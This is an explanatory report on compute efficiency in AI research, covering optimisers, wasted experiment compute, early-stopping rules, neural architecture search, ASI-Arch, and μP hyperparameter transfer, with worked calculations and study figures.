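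Muon is a clear example of a small-scale discovery that carried over to larger scale. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to a model's parameters. Muon adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, evening out the size of the update across directions so that a few don't dominate. Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024 in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips.

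In early 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models and reported that it needed about half the compute of AdamW, the usual optimiser. Moonshot first had to add a penalty on large parameters and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. Later that year it used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In tests before that run, some of the model's internal scores grew out of control, so Moonshot added a rule to limit them. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters.

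The contest's small runs were enough to find Muon and show that it was promising, but Moonshot had to fix faults that appeared only in bigger models. One success also can't show how many ideas from such contests fail later.

### Finding an idea and confirming it

The case for large runs is much stronger for confirming ideas than for finding them. Researchers found the Transformer and Muon with very little compute, but needed far more to learn how much compute the ideas would save at scale and how to make them work at that scale. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and Josephson's reply fits this distinction. He accepts that laboratories can identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs, but thinks they need mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. If so, more skilled researchers would need fewer large runs,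 but they would still need some.

Reinforcement learning is harder to test on small models, because it can strengthen only successes that occur, and weak models may rarely succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of producing a success to learn from in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten will almost always produce a success. Epoch AI considers it plausible that training GPT-2-sized models to reason would have been a waste of time, even though researchers could have thought of the idea when GPT-2 was current. A laboratory must train a capable model before it can test such an idea, but it can then start many smaller trials from that model.

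More compute also makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100. A laboratory with smaller runs would see a smaller lead and need more research taste to pursue the idea. Forethought thinks this could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, since today's large runs may have made many undiscovered ideas usable. Epoch AI's essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year, within Davidson's range of 10% to 40%.

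The historical record is biased in favour of the optimists. Researchers seldom give a large run to an idea that did poorly in small ones, so any idea that would have worked only at scale is missing from Barnett's list. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such ideas exist, but nobody knows how many there are. A laboratory could estimate the number by testing a random sample of its rejected ideas in larger runs. If it tested 60 of them, each with 1% of the compute of a frontier run, and none beat the baseline, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of its rejected ideas would do so at that size. The test would use a little over half the compute of a frontier run, and it would still miss ideas that beat the baseline only in larger runs.

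## How much compute goes to runs that teach nothing, and how much can be recovered?

A laboratory might find the compute to retest its rejected ideas by wasting less. It wastes compute when jobs crash, runs continue after the answer is clear, chips sit idle, comparisons are too noisy to settle anything, or two teams unknowingly run the same test. A run that rules out an idea does not count as waste.

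### Crashes and hardware faults

Crashes are common, but most use little compute. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) tracked a language-model project on an 800-chip Japanese cluster. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of the project's total but used only 0.3% of the chip time, probably because most failed early. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports higher losses on older clusters, where failed jobs took over a third of the chip time on a Microsoft cluster and 9.3% at the Chinese company SenseTime.

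*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) breaks down job failures at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023 by cause. Script errors, such as a missing file, accounted for about 73% of the failures but only 3% of the chip time that failed jobs used. Infrastructure faults, such as broken links between chips, accounted for 11% of the failures and 82% of that chip time.

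Hardware faults mainly affect large runs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that such faults hit jobs accounting for 19% of chip time on the larger of two Meta research clusters. Most of that work survived because jobs save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one. A job that saves every hour loses half an hour per fault on average. Jobs on 1,024 chips failed about every 7.9 hours, so with hourly saves they would lose about 6% of their time. Jobs on 8 chips failed about every 48 days and would lose less than 0.1%.

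The worst bugs for research let a run finish but invalidate its comparison. The cluster records such runs as completed, and none of these studies measures how often they occur.

### Runs that continue after the answer is clear

On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the chip time. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous maximum length and stop a run once it has converged or is clearly failing. A job's final status is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone learned from it.

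To measure this kind of waste, researchers must know which runs an answer requires. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on nine research tasks, using simulated chips that replay recorded training runs. Without help, agents based on eight models used 52% of their chip time for work the answer needed and 22% for work it didn't need, and left the chips idle for the other 26%.

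In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimisers met a rule on speed and loss. Eight could be ruled out within half an hour, and a careful schedule would have finished in 4.0 hours. The agent instead completed all 50 available training runs, which took 19.0 hours. Its answer was right, and it would have scored well on a measure of chip use because it kept the chips busy 93% of the time. The agent cost about $2 to run, and the chips cost about $520.

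These shares probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents persistently lost time. Telling the agents to keep every chip busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%. A better method had the agent first write down which runs the question needed and which early results would make others unnecessary, then used ordinary code to start and stop the runs. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time.

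People also let runs continue for a long time. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the Microsoft cluster, in which successful jobs spent an average of 62% of their chip time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest loss. Not all of that time was wasted, because 0.1% of the loss is worth about 4 log points of compute for the large model with a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7. That is enough to hide the gain from a good idea.

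### Idle chips

University clusters leave much of their hardware unused. *DeepShare* (2026) found average utilisation of 19.8% over a week on a 219-chip cluster. Jobs were still waiting during that time because their groups had used up their quotas. On a 319-chip cluster, *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half the jobs used less than 5% of a chip's computing units on average.

Clusters for language models are much busier. Median chip utilisation was 97% and 99% on Shanghai AI Laboratory's two clusters. But small jobs on these clusters are often inefficient. One test of programming ability spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and data and 19.0% checking the model's programs on ordinary processors, while the AI chip sat idle.

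On the Japanese cluster, jobs on a single eight-chip server had a median utilisation of 23%, compared with 98% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers. The single-server jobs took only 1.8% of all chip time, so raising their utilisation would have freed little compute. A laboratory that runs mostly small experiments could gain more from doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable figures for their research clusters.

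### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving is a rule for deciding which runs to stop. The researcher trains every candidate setting briefly, drops the worst, gives the rest more compute, and repeats until one remains. The original rule drops half each time, but many researchers drop two-thirds.

Suppose there are 81 settings and a full run takes 81 units of compute. The researcher trains all 81 for 1 unit each, the best 27 for 3 units, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27 and the best one for 81. Each stage uses 81 units, for a total of 405. Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. If the survivors continue from checkpoints instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

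The difficulty is knowing how early to make the first cut. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed running successive halving several times with different starting points:

| Settings at the start | First cut after | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 unit | 405 |
| 27 | 3 units | 324 |
| 9 | 9 units | 243 |
| 6 | 27 units | 324 |
| 5 | no cut | 405 |

Together these schedules test 128 settings with 1,701 units, about a sixth of what full runs would take. On three image-recognition tasks, Li and colleagues found good settings over 20 times faster this way than by training random settings to the end. On two of the tasks, repeating only the schedule with the earliest cuts did even better, so the protection that Hyperband offers slows the search when early results are reliable.

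### When learning curves cross

Early cuts fail when a slow starter would have won. Suppose that after t units of training, most settings have a loss of 2.5 + 0.5/t, while one has 2.3 + 1.5/t. After 1 unit, the unusual setting has a loss of 3.8 and the others have 3.0, so successive halving drops it. It would have overtaken the others at 5 units and been ahead by 0.19 at the end of a full run. Hyperband would find such a setting only in the last three schedules, which together test 20 settings. If one setting in 81 is of this kind, those schedules have about a 22% chance of including one.

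*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) reports that it is easy to find curves that cross several times among the top dozen in almost any of its larger tuning studies. Yan, Mohr and Viering's *LCDB 1.1* (2025) found that crossing curves also make successive halving less reliable when the researcher varies the amount of data instead of training time. Its evidence comes mostly from older methods on tabular data, so it may not apply to language models.

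One remedy is to predict the rest of each curve and compare the predicted final losses. In the example, fitting the formula a + b/t to the losses at 1 and 3 units predicts final losses of 2.5 for the ordinary settings and 2.3 for the unusual ones, so the researcher would correctly keep the unusual settings. But real runs are noisy, and nobody knows the right formula in advance. Yan and colleagues note that fitted formulas often do no better than picking whichever option is ahead at the last measurement.

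*Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) instead trained a model to estimate the probability that a run would beat the best one so far, and stopped runs when that probability was low. The method sometimes stopped the better run by mistake, but in one such case the final accuracies differed by only 0.0022. Prediction is most useful for stopping runs that are far behind, because mistakes between runs with similar final accuracy matter less.

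### Comparisons too noisy to decide anything

Suppose a new recipe is better by half a standard deviation of the random variation between runs. With one run of each recipe, the better one comes out ahead only 64% of the time. A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. To give it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about

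n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² runs of each option

where d is the difference in standard deviations. For d = 0.5, n is 63. The 32 runs calculated earlier for a gap of this size usually pick the better option, but they would pass this test only about half the time.

Pairing each run of one recipe with a similar run of the other can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation cancels out. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the comparison needs about 63 × (1 − ρ) pairs, or 13 if ρ is 0.8.

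Runs are usually paired by sharing random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values and the order of its data. Sharing only one of these seeds may help very little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both starting values and data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the starting values did. Sharing the data order would therefore reduce 63 runs only to about 54, though an estimate from five models is rough. Very small differences early in training can grow until they produce most of the usual variation, and a new recipe itself introduces such differences. Researchers should measure how much pairing helps before relying on it.

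Later stages of training can be noisier. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five random seeds, and accuracy on one task had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. That project had been reporting differences too small for its experiments to detect.

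Testing adds noise even when the model stays the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, and scores on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 15 percentage points. Repeating a test reduces this noise and takes far less compute than repeating a training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also gives a way to estimate noise in large runs with little compute, by measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run.

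Cluster records don't show how many comparisons are too noisy to be useful. This could be the largest source of waste, since every run in such a comparison may finish normally and keep its chips fully busy.

### Reusing runs and records

Experiments that differ only late in training can share a beginning. Suppose ten variants differ only in the last fifth of a run. Training each from scratch takes ten full runs of compute, while training one shared beginning and ten endings takes 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 full runs. Branches from one checkpoint also share the random variation from earlier training, which makes them easier to compare. But the variant that does best from one checkpoint may not do best from another, and branching can't test changes to the start of training.

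A single run can also test several changes. Comparing seven changes with a baseline takes 504 runs if each change and the baseline get 63. A factorial design varies all seven at once, so each change is present in half the runs and balanced against the others. With 128 such runs, 64 include any given change and 64 leave it out, which gives slightly better precision for about a quarter of the compute. This works only if the effects are roughly additive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) runs several experiments within one pretraining run, and proposes short continued-training tests to check beforehand whether the experiments would interfere with each other.

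No cluster study measures how often teams duplicate each other's experiments, but the risk grows with the number of researchers. If 10 agents each pick one of 100 ideas at random, less than 5% of their runs are duplicates on average. With 100 agents, 37% are. Copies of one model would probably duplicate each other's runs more often, because they tend to pick the same ideas.

A shared log of failed experiments would help, especially if agents read all of it before proposing a run. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, a language model diagnosed crashes from their logs and wrote a rule for recognising each new fault. The laboratory estimated informally that the system reduced manual intervention by about 90%. But agents don't automatically learn from their records. In a study cited by Pakhomov and colleagues of AIDE, an agent that searches through many versions of a program, 46% of the versions hit a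 bug that had already appeared in the same search.

Logs can also spread mistakes. In the half-standard-deviation example, the better recipe looks worse 36% of the time when each recipe is run once. If the log entry is only "tried it, didn't work", every agent that reads it may avoid a good idea. The entry should include the number of runs, the noise and how carefully the researcher tuned the settings.

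### Savings that happen once and savings that compound

If a laboratory wastes half its experiment compute, removing all the waste doubles the number of useful runs, but this can happen only once. For the agents in *ComputeWise*, removing only idle time would multiply useful work per chip-hour by 1.35, removing only unneeded runs by 1.28, and removing both by 1.92. Keeping such a gain takes continued work. Over one year, the rate on Meta's larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days as new faults appeared and engineers fixed old ones.

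The 16-fold saving from successive halving is also a one-time gain, and few laboratories would get all of it, because their researchers already stop runs that are clearly failing.

Savings can compound when they reduce the compute needed for later experiments, since those experiments may lead to further savings. If a year's discoveries reduce training compute by 20 log points, the same chips can run about 22% more trials of the same quality the next year, provided that useful experiments don't have to grow along with frontier runs. Recovering wasted compute would bring the first of these discoveries sooner.

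## What did automated search for models and settings achieve?

Better stopping rules let a laboratory drop weak ideas sooner, but somebody still has to choose the ideas. Since 2016, researchers have tried to automate that choice. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program proposes neural network designs, trains them, and uses the results to decide what to propose next. NAS is part of automated machine learning (AutoML), which also covers the search for good training settings. NAS was the first large test of machines choosing AI experiments, and later studies measured how much those choices improved the results.

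### The parts of a search

Every NAS system has a search space, a search strategy and a way to evaluate designs. The search space is the set of designs that the system can propose. The strategy picks the next design to try, at random or by learning from earlier results. Evaluation usually means training the design and measuring its accuracy, which takes nearly all the compute.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a network as a list of choices. Each layer had 4 possible filter heights, 4 widths and 4 numbers of filters, which makes 64 combinations. A 15-layer network could take about 10^27 forms, not counting the possible connections between layers. A small neural network called the controller generated these lists one at a time. The system trained each design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, then used the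 design's accuracy as the reward to train the controller by reinforcement learning.

The system trained 12,800 designs, using 800 chips at once. After further tuning of its training settings, the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, close to the 3.46% reached by one of the best human designs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the chips ran for three to four weeks. That is 16,800 to 22,400 chip-days, or about 1.3 to 1.8 per design.

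### Cheaper evaluation through shared weights

Later systems used less compute. NASNet, from 2017, searched for a small block of layers and built the whole network from copies of it. Its search took about 2,000 chip-days and lowered the error to 2.65%.

The largest saving in compute came from weight sharing, which *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced in a system called ENAS. Instead of training thousands of separate networks, ENAS trains one large network that contains all the options and treats each design as a path through it. Training one design updates the weights along its path, and any later design that uses the same component starts from those weights. A single ENAS search took about half a chip-day, less than a thousandth of the compute NASNet used, although it may take several attempts to find a good design.

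DARTS, another system from 2018, also shares weights, but it blends all the options at each point in the network instead of trying designs one by one. Each option has a strength that training adjusts like an ordinary parameter, and the final design keeps the strongest options. DARTS reached an error of 2.76% in about 5 chip-days.

Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimated the chip time needed to evaluate one design on CIFAR-10 in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Full training took 4 chip-hours, stopping weak designs early reduced the average to 19 minutes, and weight sharing reduced it to about 0.8 minutes.

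Sharing weights saves compute but can make the ranking of designs less accurate, because a shared parameter has to serve many designs and may suit none of them well. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in search spaces small enough to know the true ranking. In one space, they trained all 32 possible designs for a language model separately, ten times each, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from shared weights. The two rankings were unrelated. For image networks, the rank correlation was 0.195, which means that shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order.

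At that accuracy, shared-weight evaluation can find worse designs than full training does with the same compute. If scores are normally distributed, ranking 60% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.30 between estimated and true quality. By Li and Talwalkar's figures, ten full training runs use as much compute as 3,000 shared-weight evaluations. The top-ranked of those 3,000 designs would on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the mean, while the best of ten fully trained designs would be about 1.5 better. Other ways of training the shared network may rank designs more accurately. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier team used a different training scheme and found a strong correlation, though on a small sample of designs.

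### How much better than random?

To show that a search strategy works, researchers must compare it with random choice from the same search space. Early comparisons were weak. The ENAS team tested a single random design, and the DARTS team tested 8 in one experiment and 24 in another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and used a relative of Hyperband to stop poor designs early. This let random search try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10.

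| Method | Average error on CIFAR-10 | Search cost in chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| ENAS | 2.89% (best result) | 0.5 for one attempt |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% (best result 2.85%) | 9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |

DARTS still did only slightly better than random search. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with shared weights five more times, the average error over all six runs was 2.92%. On a small collection of news text, DARTS had a loss only 0.012 lower than random search with early stopping with equal compute, and one run of random search with shared weights beat both. Of 12 recent NAS papers at leading conferences, none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

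Yu and colleagues used a weaker baseline, comparing each search with a single design drawn at random. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each. On the news text, the random designs did better on average than those from DARTS and NAO, and about as well as those from ENAS. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat random designs, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperformed random sampling, although ENAS and NAO had small but reliable gains on CIFAR-10 in the paper's own statistical tests.

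Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they compared eight designs from the search with eight random designs from the same space, all trained identically. The searched designs were worse on average in 13 of the 40 combinations. The largest improvement from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Better training recipes, with tricks such as altering the images and training for longer, raised the accuracy of random designs by more than 3 points.

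Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so picking the best design in this sample would have gained only about half a percentage point over the average. Random variation also made the designs harder to rank. Retraining 32 of them with a different random seed reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Replacing the layer types with deliberately inferior ones lowered the average by only 0.18 points.

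The human designers of the search space had already excluded almost every bad network, which left little for the search to find. In terms of the identity for research progress, weight sharing allowed far more runs per unit of compute, but the gain per hit was tiny. The published figures for search compute also omit some of the work behind the results. Yang and colleagues found no report of the time spent tuning settings for any of the NAS methods they examined.

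### Searches that worked

These critiques cover a few narrow search spaces. In *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of more than 1,000 papers, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) say that NAS has beaten the best human designs on many tasks.

EfficientNet, which Google researchers published in 2019, is probably the best-known success. The researchers used a search to design a small image network, then enlarged it with a rule that increases depth, width and image resolution together. The largest version matched the accuracy of the best earlier network with about an eighth of the parameters. The search deserves only part of the credit, because the researchers devised the rule themselves.

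Two later Google projects used evolutionary program search, which makes random changes to code and keeps the versions that perform best. Primer, from 2021, is a modified Transformer. Its most useful changes were squaring the output of a simple function inside each layer and adding a small filter over neighbouring words to the attention mechanism. Its developers reported that, at 500 million parameters, it needed about a quarter of the training compute of a standard Transformer. Lion, from 2023, is an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged update and needs less memory than the usual AdamW. It did well on image models but hasn't replaced AdamW for language models.

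Automated search has been more consistently useful for tuning training settings. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of each untried setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is to try the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far:

expected improvement = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

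Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty and b is the best score so far. Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80%. One setting has a predicted accuracy of 80.2% with an uncertainty of 0.2 points, so its expected improvement is 0.22 points. Another has a predicted accuracy of 79% with an uncertainty of 2 points, so its expected improvement is 0.40 points. The rule picks the second setting because it has a better chance of a large gain.

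A public contest in 2020 tested automated search methods on tuning problems that the entrants hadn't seen. The programs ran without human help and could try only a small number of settings. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* that Bayesian optimisation clearly beat random search.

Random search probably did worse here than in NAS because settings differ more in quality. In Lourie and colleagues' smallest models, for example, only about one in 13 random settings came close to the best result. Neighbouring settings also tend to give similar results, so each run provides information about many other settings.

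Bayesian optimisation and early stopping remain standard tools for tuning. Architecture search is still useful for fitting a network to particular hardware. In 2025, for example, NVIDIA used it to shrink a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 49 billion parameters. But leading language models are still based on the Transformer, which human researchers designed.

### ASI-Arch and its straight line

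Language models can write the code for a new network, so they don't need a fixed search space. *Language Modeling by Language Models* reported in 2025 that such a system produced and tested 1,062 designs with up to 350 million parameters.

ASI-Arch's developers made a bolder claim in the same year, at first calling it an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that defeated the world's best Go players. The revised paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a loop in which language-model agents propose a design, write its code, train it and analyse the result. The agents tried to improve DeltaNet, a network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a standard Transformer's grows with the square of the length.

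ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 chip-hours.

Xu and colleagues plotted the number of discoveries against the number of experiments and got nearly a straight line. The line shows only that the discovery rate stayed constant, at about one per 17 experiments, though they conclude from it that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. Random sampling from an unchanging pool of designs would also give a straight line, because a design counts as a discovery if it beats a fixed baseline, not the best design so far.

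Counting records, meaning designs that beat every earlier one, gives a very different result. If designs come from an unchanging pool, the expected number of records after n experiments is about ln(n) + 0.58. That is about 8 records after 1,773 experiments, and doubling the number of experiments adds only 0.7. A search that learns from its results should set more records, but the count of 105 can't show whether ASI-Arch did.

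The number of discoveries also depends on how many designs Xu and colleagues chose to test at the larger size. About 70% of those they tested passed, but they never tested about 1,200 others that had passed the first stage. Testing more of these would probably have raised the count without any new ideas.

The improvements are also small. The five final designs scored between 0.07 and 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average over 14 tests. Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers had published as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. Most of that difference came from a 6.6-point drop on a single yes-or-no test, so differences of less than a point may well be noise.

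It is also unclear whether the new designs save compute. All models trained on the same amount of text, but the five new ones processed it 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the chip time the new models took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text.

There is better evidence that ASI-Arch's proposals were good. Xu and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, a general program-search system, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts, versus 8.3% for OpenEvolve, and its best design had a lower loss. But the main experiments don't compare ASI-Arch with random changes to DeltaNet, and earlier NAS methods did poorly in that kind of comparison.

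### When agents write the search space

Agents that can rewrite the search space may avoid the low ceiling that limited those methods. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by separating the writing of the space from the search within it. For each task, a language model first tried up to 160 designs and kept the best. It then marked up to 20 components in that design that could change and wrote up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, an ordinary search algorithm tried up to 160 combinations. The resulting networks beat all published results on 11 of 17 tasks.

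Random search did about as well as evolutionary search within the finished space, each winning on three of six tasks. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. The table compares random search's errors in a space that the language model wrote and in einspace, a general-purpose space that people designed.

| Task | Model-written space, 160 trials | Einspace, 1,000 trials |
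|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | 0.46% | 12.99% |
| Classifying grids of four photographs | 11.28% | 69.10% |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 33.51% | 38.54% |

Even counting the 160 trials for the starting design, the model-written space needed less than a third as many trials. Part of the advantage came from the training recipe, which the language model also chose. But when Jeong and colleagues retrained their final networks with einspace's recipe, the networks still beat einspace's results on four of six tasks.

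The design of the network also mattered more here than in the 2019 studies. On the photograph grids, the language model's first design had an error of 70%. Tuning only the recipe lowered this to 57%, while changing both design and recipe lowered it to 11%. The language model could propose bad designs as well as good ones, so finding a good one helped much more. But the tasks were small, and each network had to fit on one old chip. Weaker language models sometimes failed to write a usable search space. The final search stage produced statistically reliable improvements on only three of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues repeated.

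Language models have less of an advantage when the search space is fixed. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared tuning methods with equal budgets on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's public set-up in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. Conventional algorithms consistently beat language models at choosing from a fixed list of settings. Letting the language models edit the training code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The best method combined a conventional algorithm with a language model, which chose 30% of the trials. The paper tested only one task, and newer models may do better.

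The lesson of 2019 therefore applies only partly to research agents. However clever an agent is, it can't save much compute by choosing among options that are about equally good. It can save more by writing better options, but it may be drawing mostly on what people already know. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 best designs. It attributed 48.6% of them to published papers, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to original thinking. If that is roughly right, gains could slow once agents have combined the ideas already in the literature, unless their own experiments keep producing new ones.

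Li and Talwalkar proposed a measure that would separate these effects. A method's "multiple of random search" is how many times as much compute random search would need to get the same result. If random search uses the space that the agent wrote, the multiple measures the agent's skill at choosing. If it uses a space that people wrote, the multiple also includes the value of the new options. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the multiple for choosing was close to 1, while the new space and its training recipe together gave a factor of more than 3 on the three tasks in the table.

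## Can theory replace experimental runs?

However well researchers choose which designs to test, they still have to train those designs. A good enough theory would save some of that compute too, because they could calculate the result instead. They already do this in simple cases, such as calculating how much memory multi-query attention saves. A prediction can replace a run if it is accurate enough that the run's result wouldn't change the laboratory's decision.

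In the earlier example of a change that either saves 10 log points or wastes 5, a perfect test was worth 3 points. If a theory raised the chance of success from 30% to 95%, the laboratory would adopt the change untested, and a perfect test would be worth only 0.25 points. A test run would then be worthwhile only if it took less than about 0.25% of the compute the laboratory plans to use with the recipe.

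Predictions of numerical settings can be rougher, because a small error does very little harm. Near the best learning rate, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, where the error is the number of doublings away from the best value. If a learning rate twice the best value wastes 8% of a run's compute, one that is 1.4 times the best wastes about 2%, and one that is 1.2 times the best wastes about 0.5%.

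### Maximal update parametrisation

The best example of theory saving runs concerns the learning rate. A network's width, n, is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Each value in the next layer is a weighted sum of those n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights start at random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If each weight starts with a size of about 1/√n, h is about 1 at any width. But during training, each weight changes in a direction that depends on its own input, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so h changes by about η·n.

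If η is 0.001, h changes by 0.26 per step at a width of 256 and by 4.1 at a width of 4,096. The wide network overshoots, so it needs a lower learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this effect in small image-recognition networks. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest.

Lowering the learning rate everywhere makes the embedding layer learn too slowly. This layer is a lookup table that turns each token into a list of n numbers, so its output doesn't involve a sum over n inputs. Dividing the learning rate by 16 at a width of 4,096 corrects the other layers, but the embeddings then learn at a sixteenth of the speed.

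Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, instead gives each part of the network its own rule. The theory behind it comes from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). These are the rules for a Transformer trained with Adam when the width grows by a factor of m:

| Setting | Ordinary practice | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | unchanged | divide by m |
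| Typical starting weight, hidden layers | divide by √m | divide by √m |
| Typical starting weight, output layer | divide by √m | divide by m |
| Attention scores, for attention heads of size d | divide by √d | divide by d |

Under the μP rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so a researcher can tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one. This is called hyperparameter transfer. *Tensor Programs V* tested it on a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same compute allowed either 5 trials on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. When the researchers copied settings without μP, training broke down.

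The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tried random settings on a small model with about 40 million parameters, made by reducing GPT-3's width from 4,096 to 256. The search used 7% as much compute as training the full model. With settings copied from the small model, the full model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different kind of attention and also had lower numerical precision, so μP may not be the reason for the lower loss.

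The theory removed the need for large tuning runs, but small ones were still necessary. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, don't transfer from small models to large ones, because the best choice also depends on the amount of data. Training the large model is worthwhile only because the loss keeps improving as models get wider, and the researchers couldn't explain why the best settings stabilise at a small width while the loss does not.

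### Corrections from later experiments

The original theory covered width, but developers also make models deeper. In a Transformer with L layers, each layer adds its output to a running total, and researchers can scale that output by L^(−α). *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) extended the theory to depth. It favoured an α of ½ but argued that settings wouldn't fully transfer at any α. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues found that settings did transfer from 2 layers to 128 with an α of 1. At 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, this approach used 12% less compute than μP for models of the best shape, and 34% less for a model with 179 layers.

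Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) got a third result in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. Settings transferred at both ½ and 1, with ½ slightly better for the largest model. They also corrected an error in one of the rules Dey and colleagues had derived. By tuning each type of component separately in a 50-million-parameter model, they reached the same loss 2.3 times faster than with the best shared settings. When they transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times, which is still a saving of 28 log points.

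The most serious correction is to the central assumption that changes to the weights keep adding up in proportion to width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language-model training and found that it held only briefly at the start. The theory assumes a network far wider than the number of examples in each update, but in these experiments each update averaged over about a million tokens, while the layers were at most 6,144 wide.

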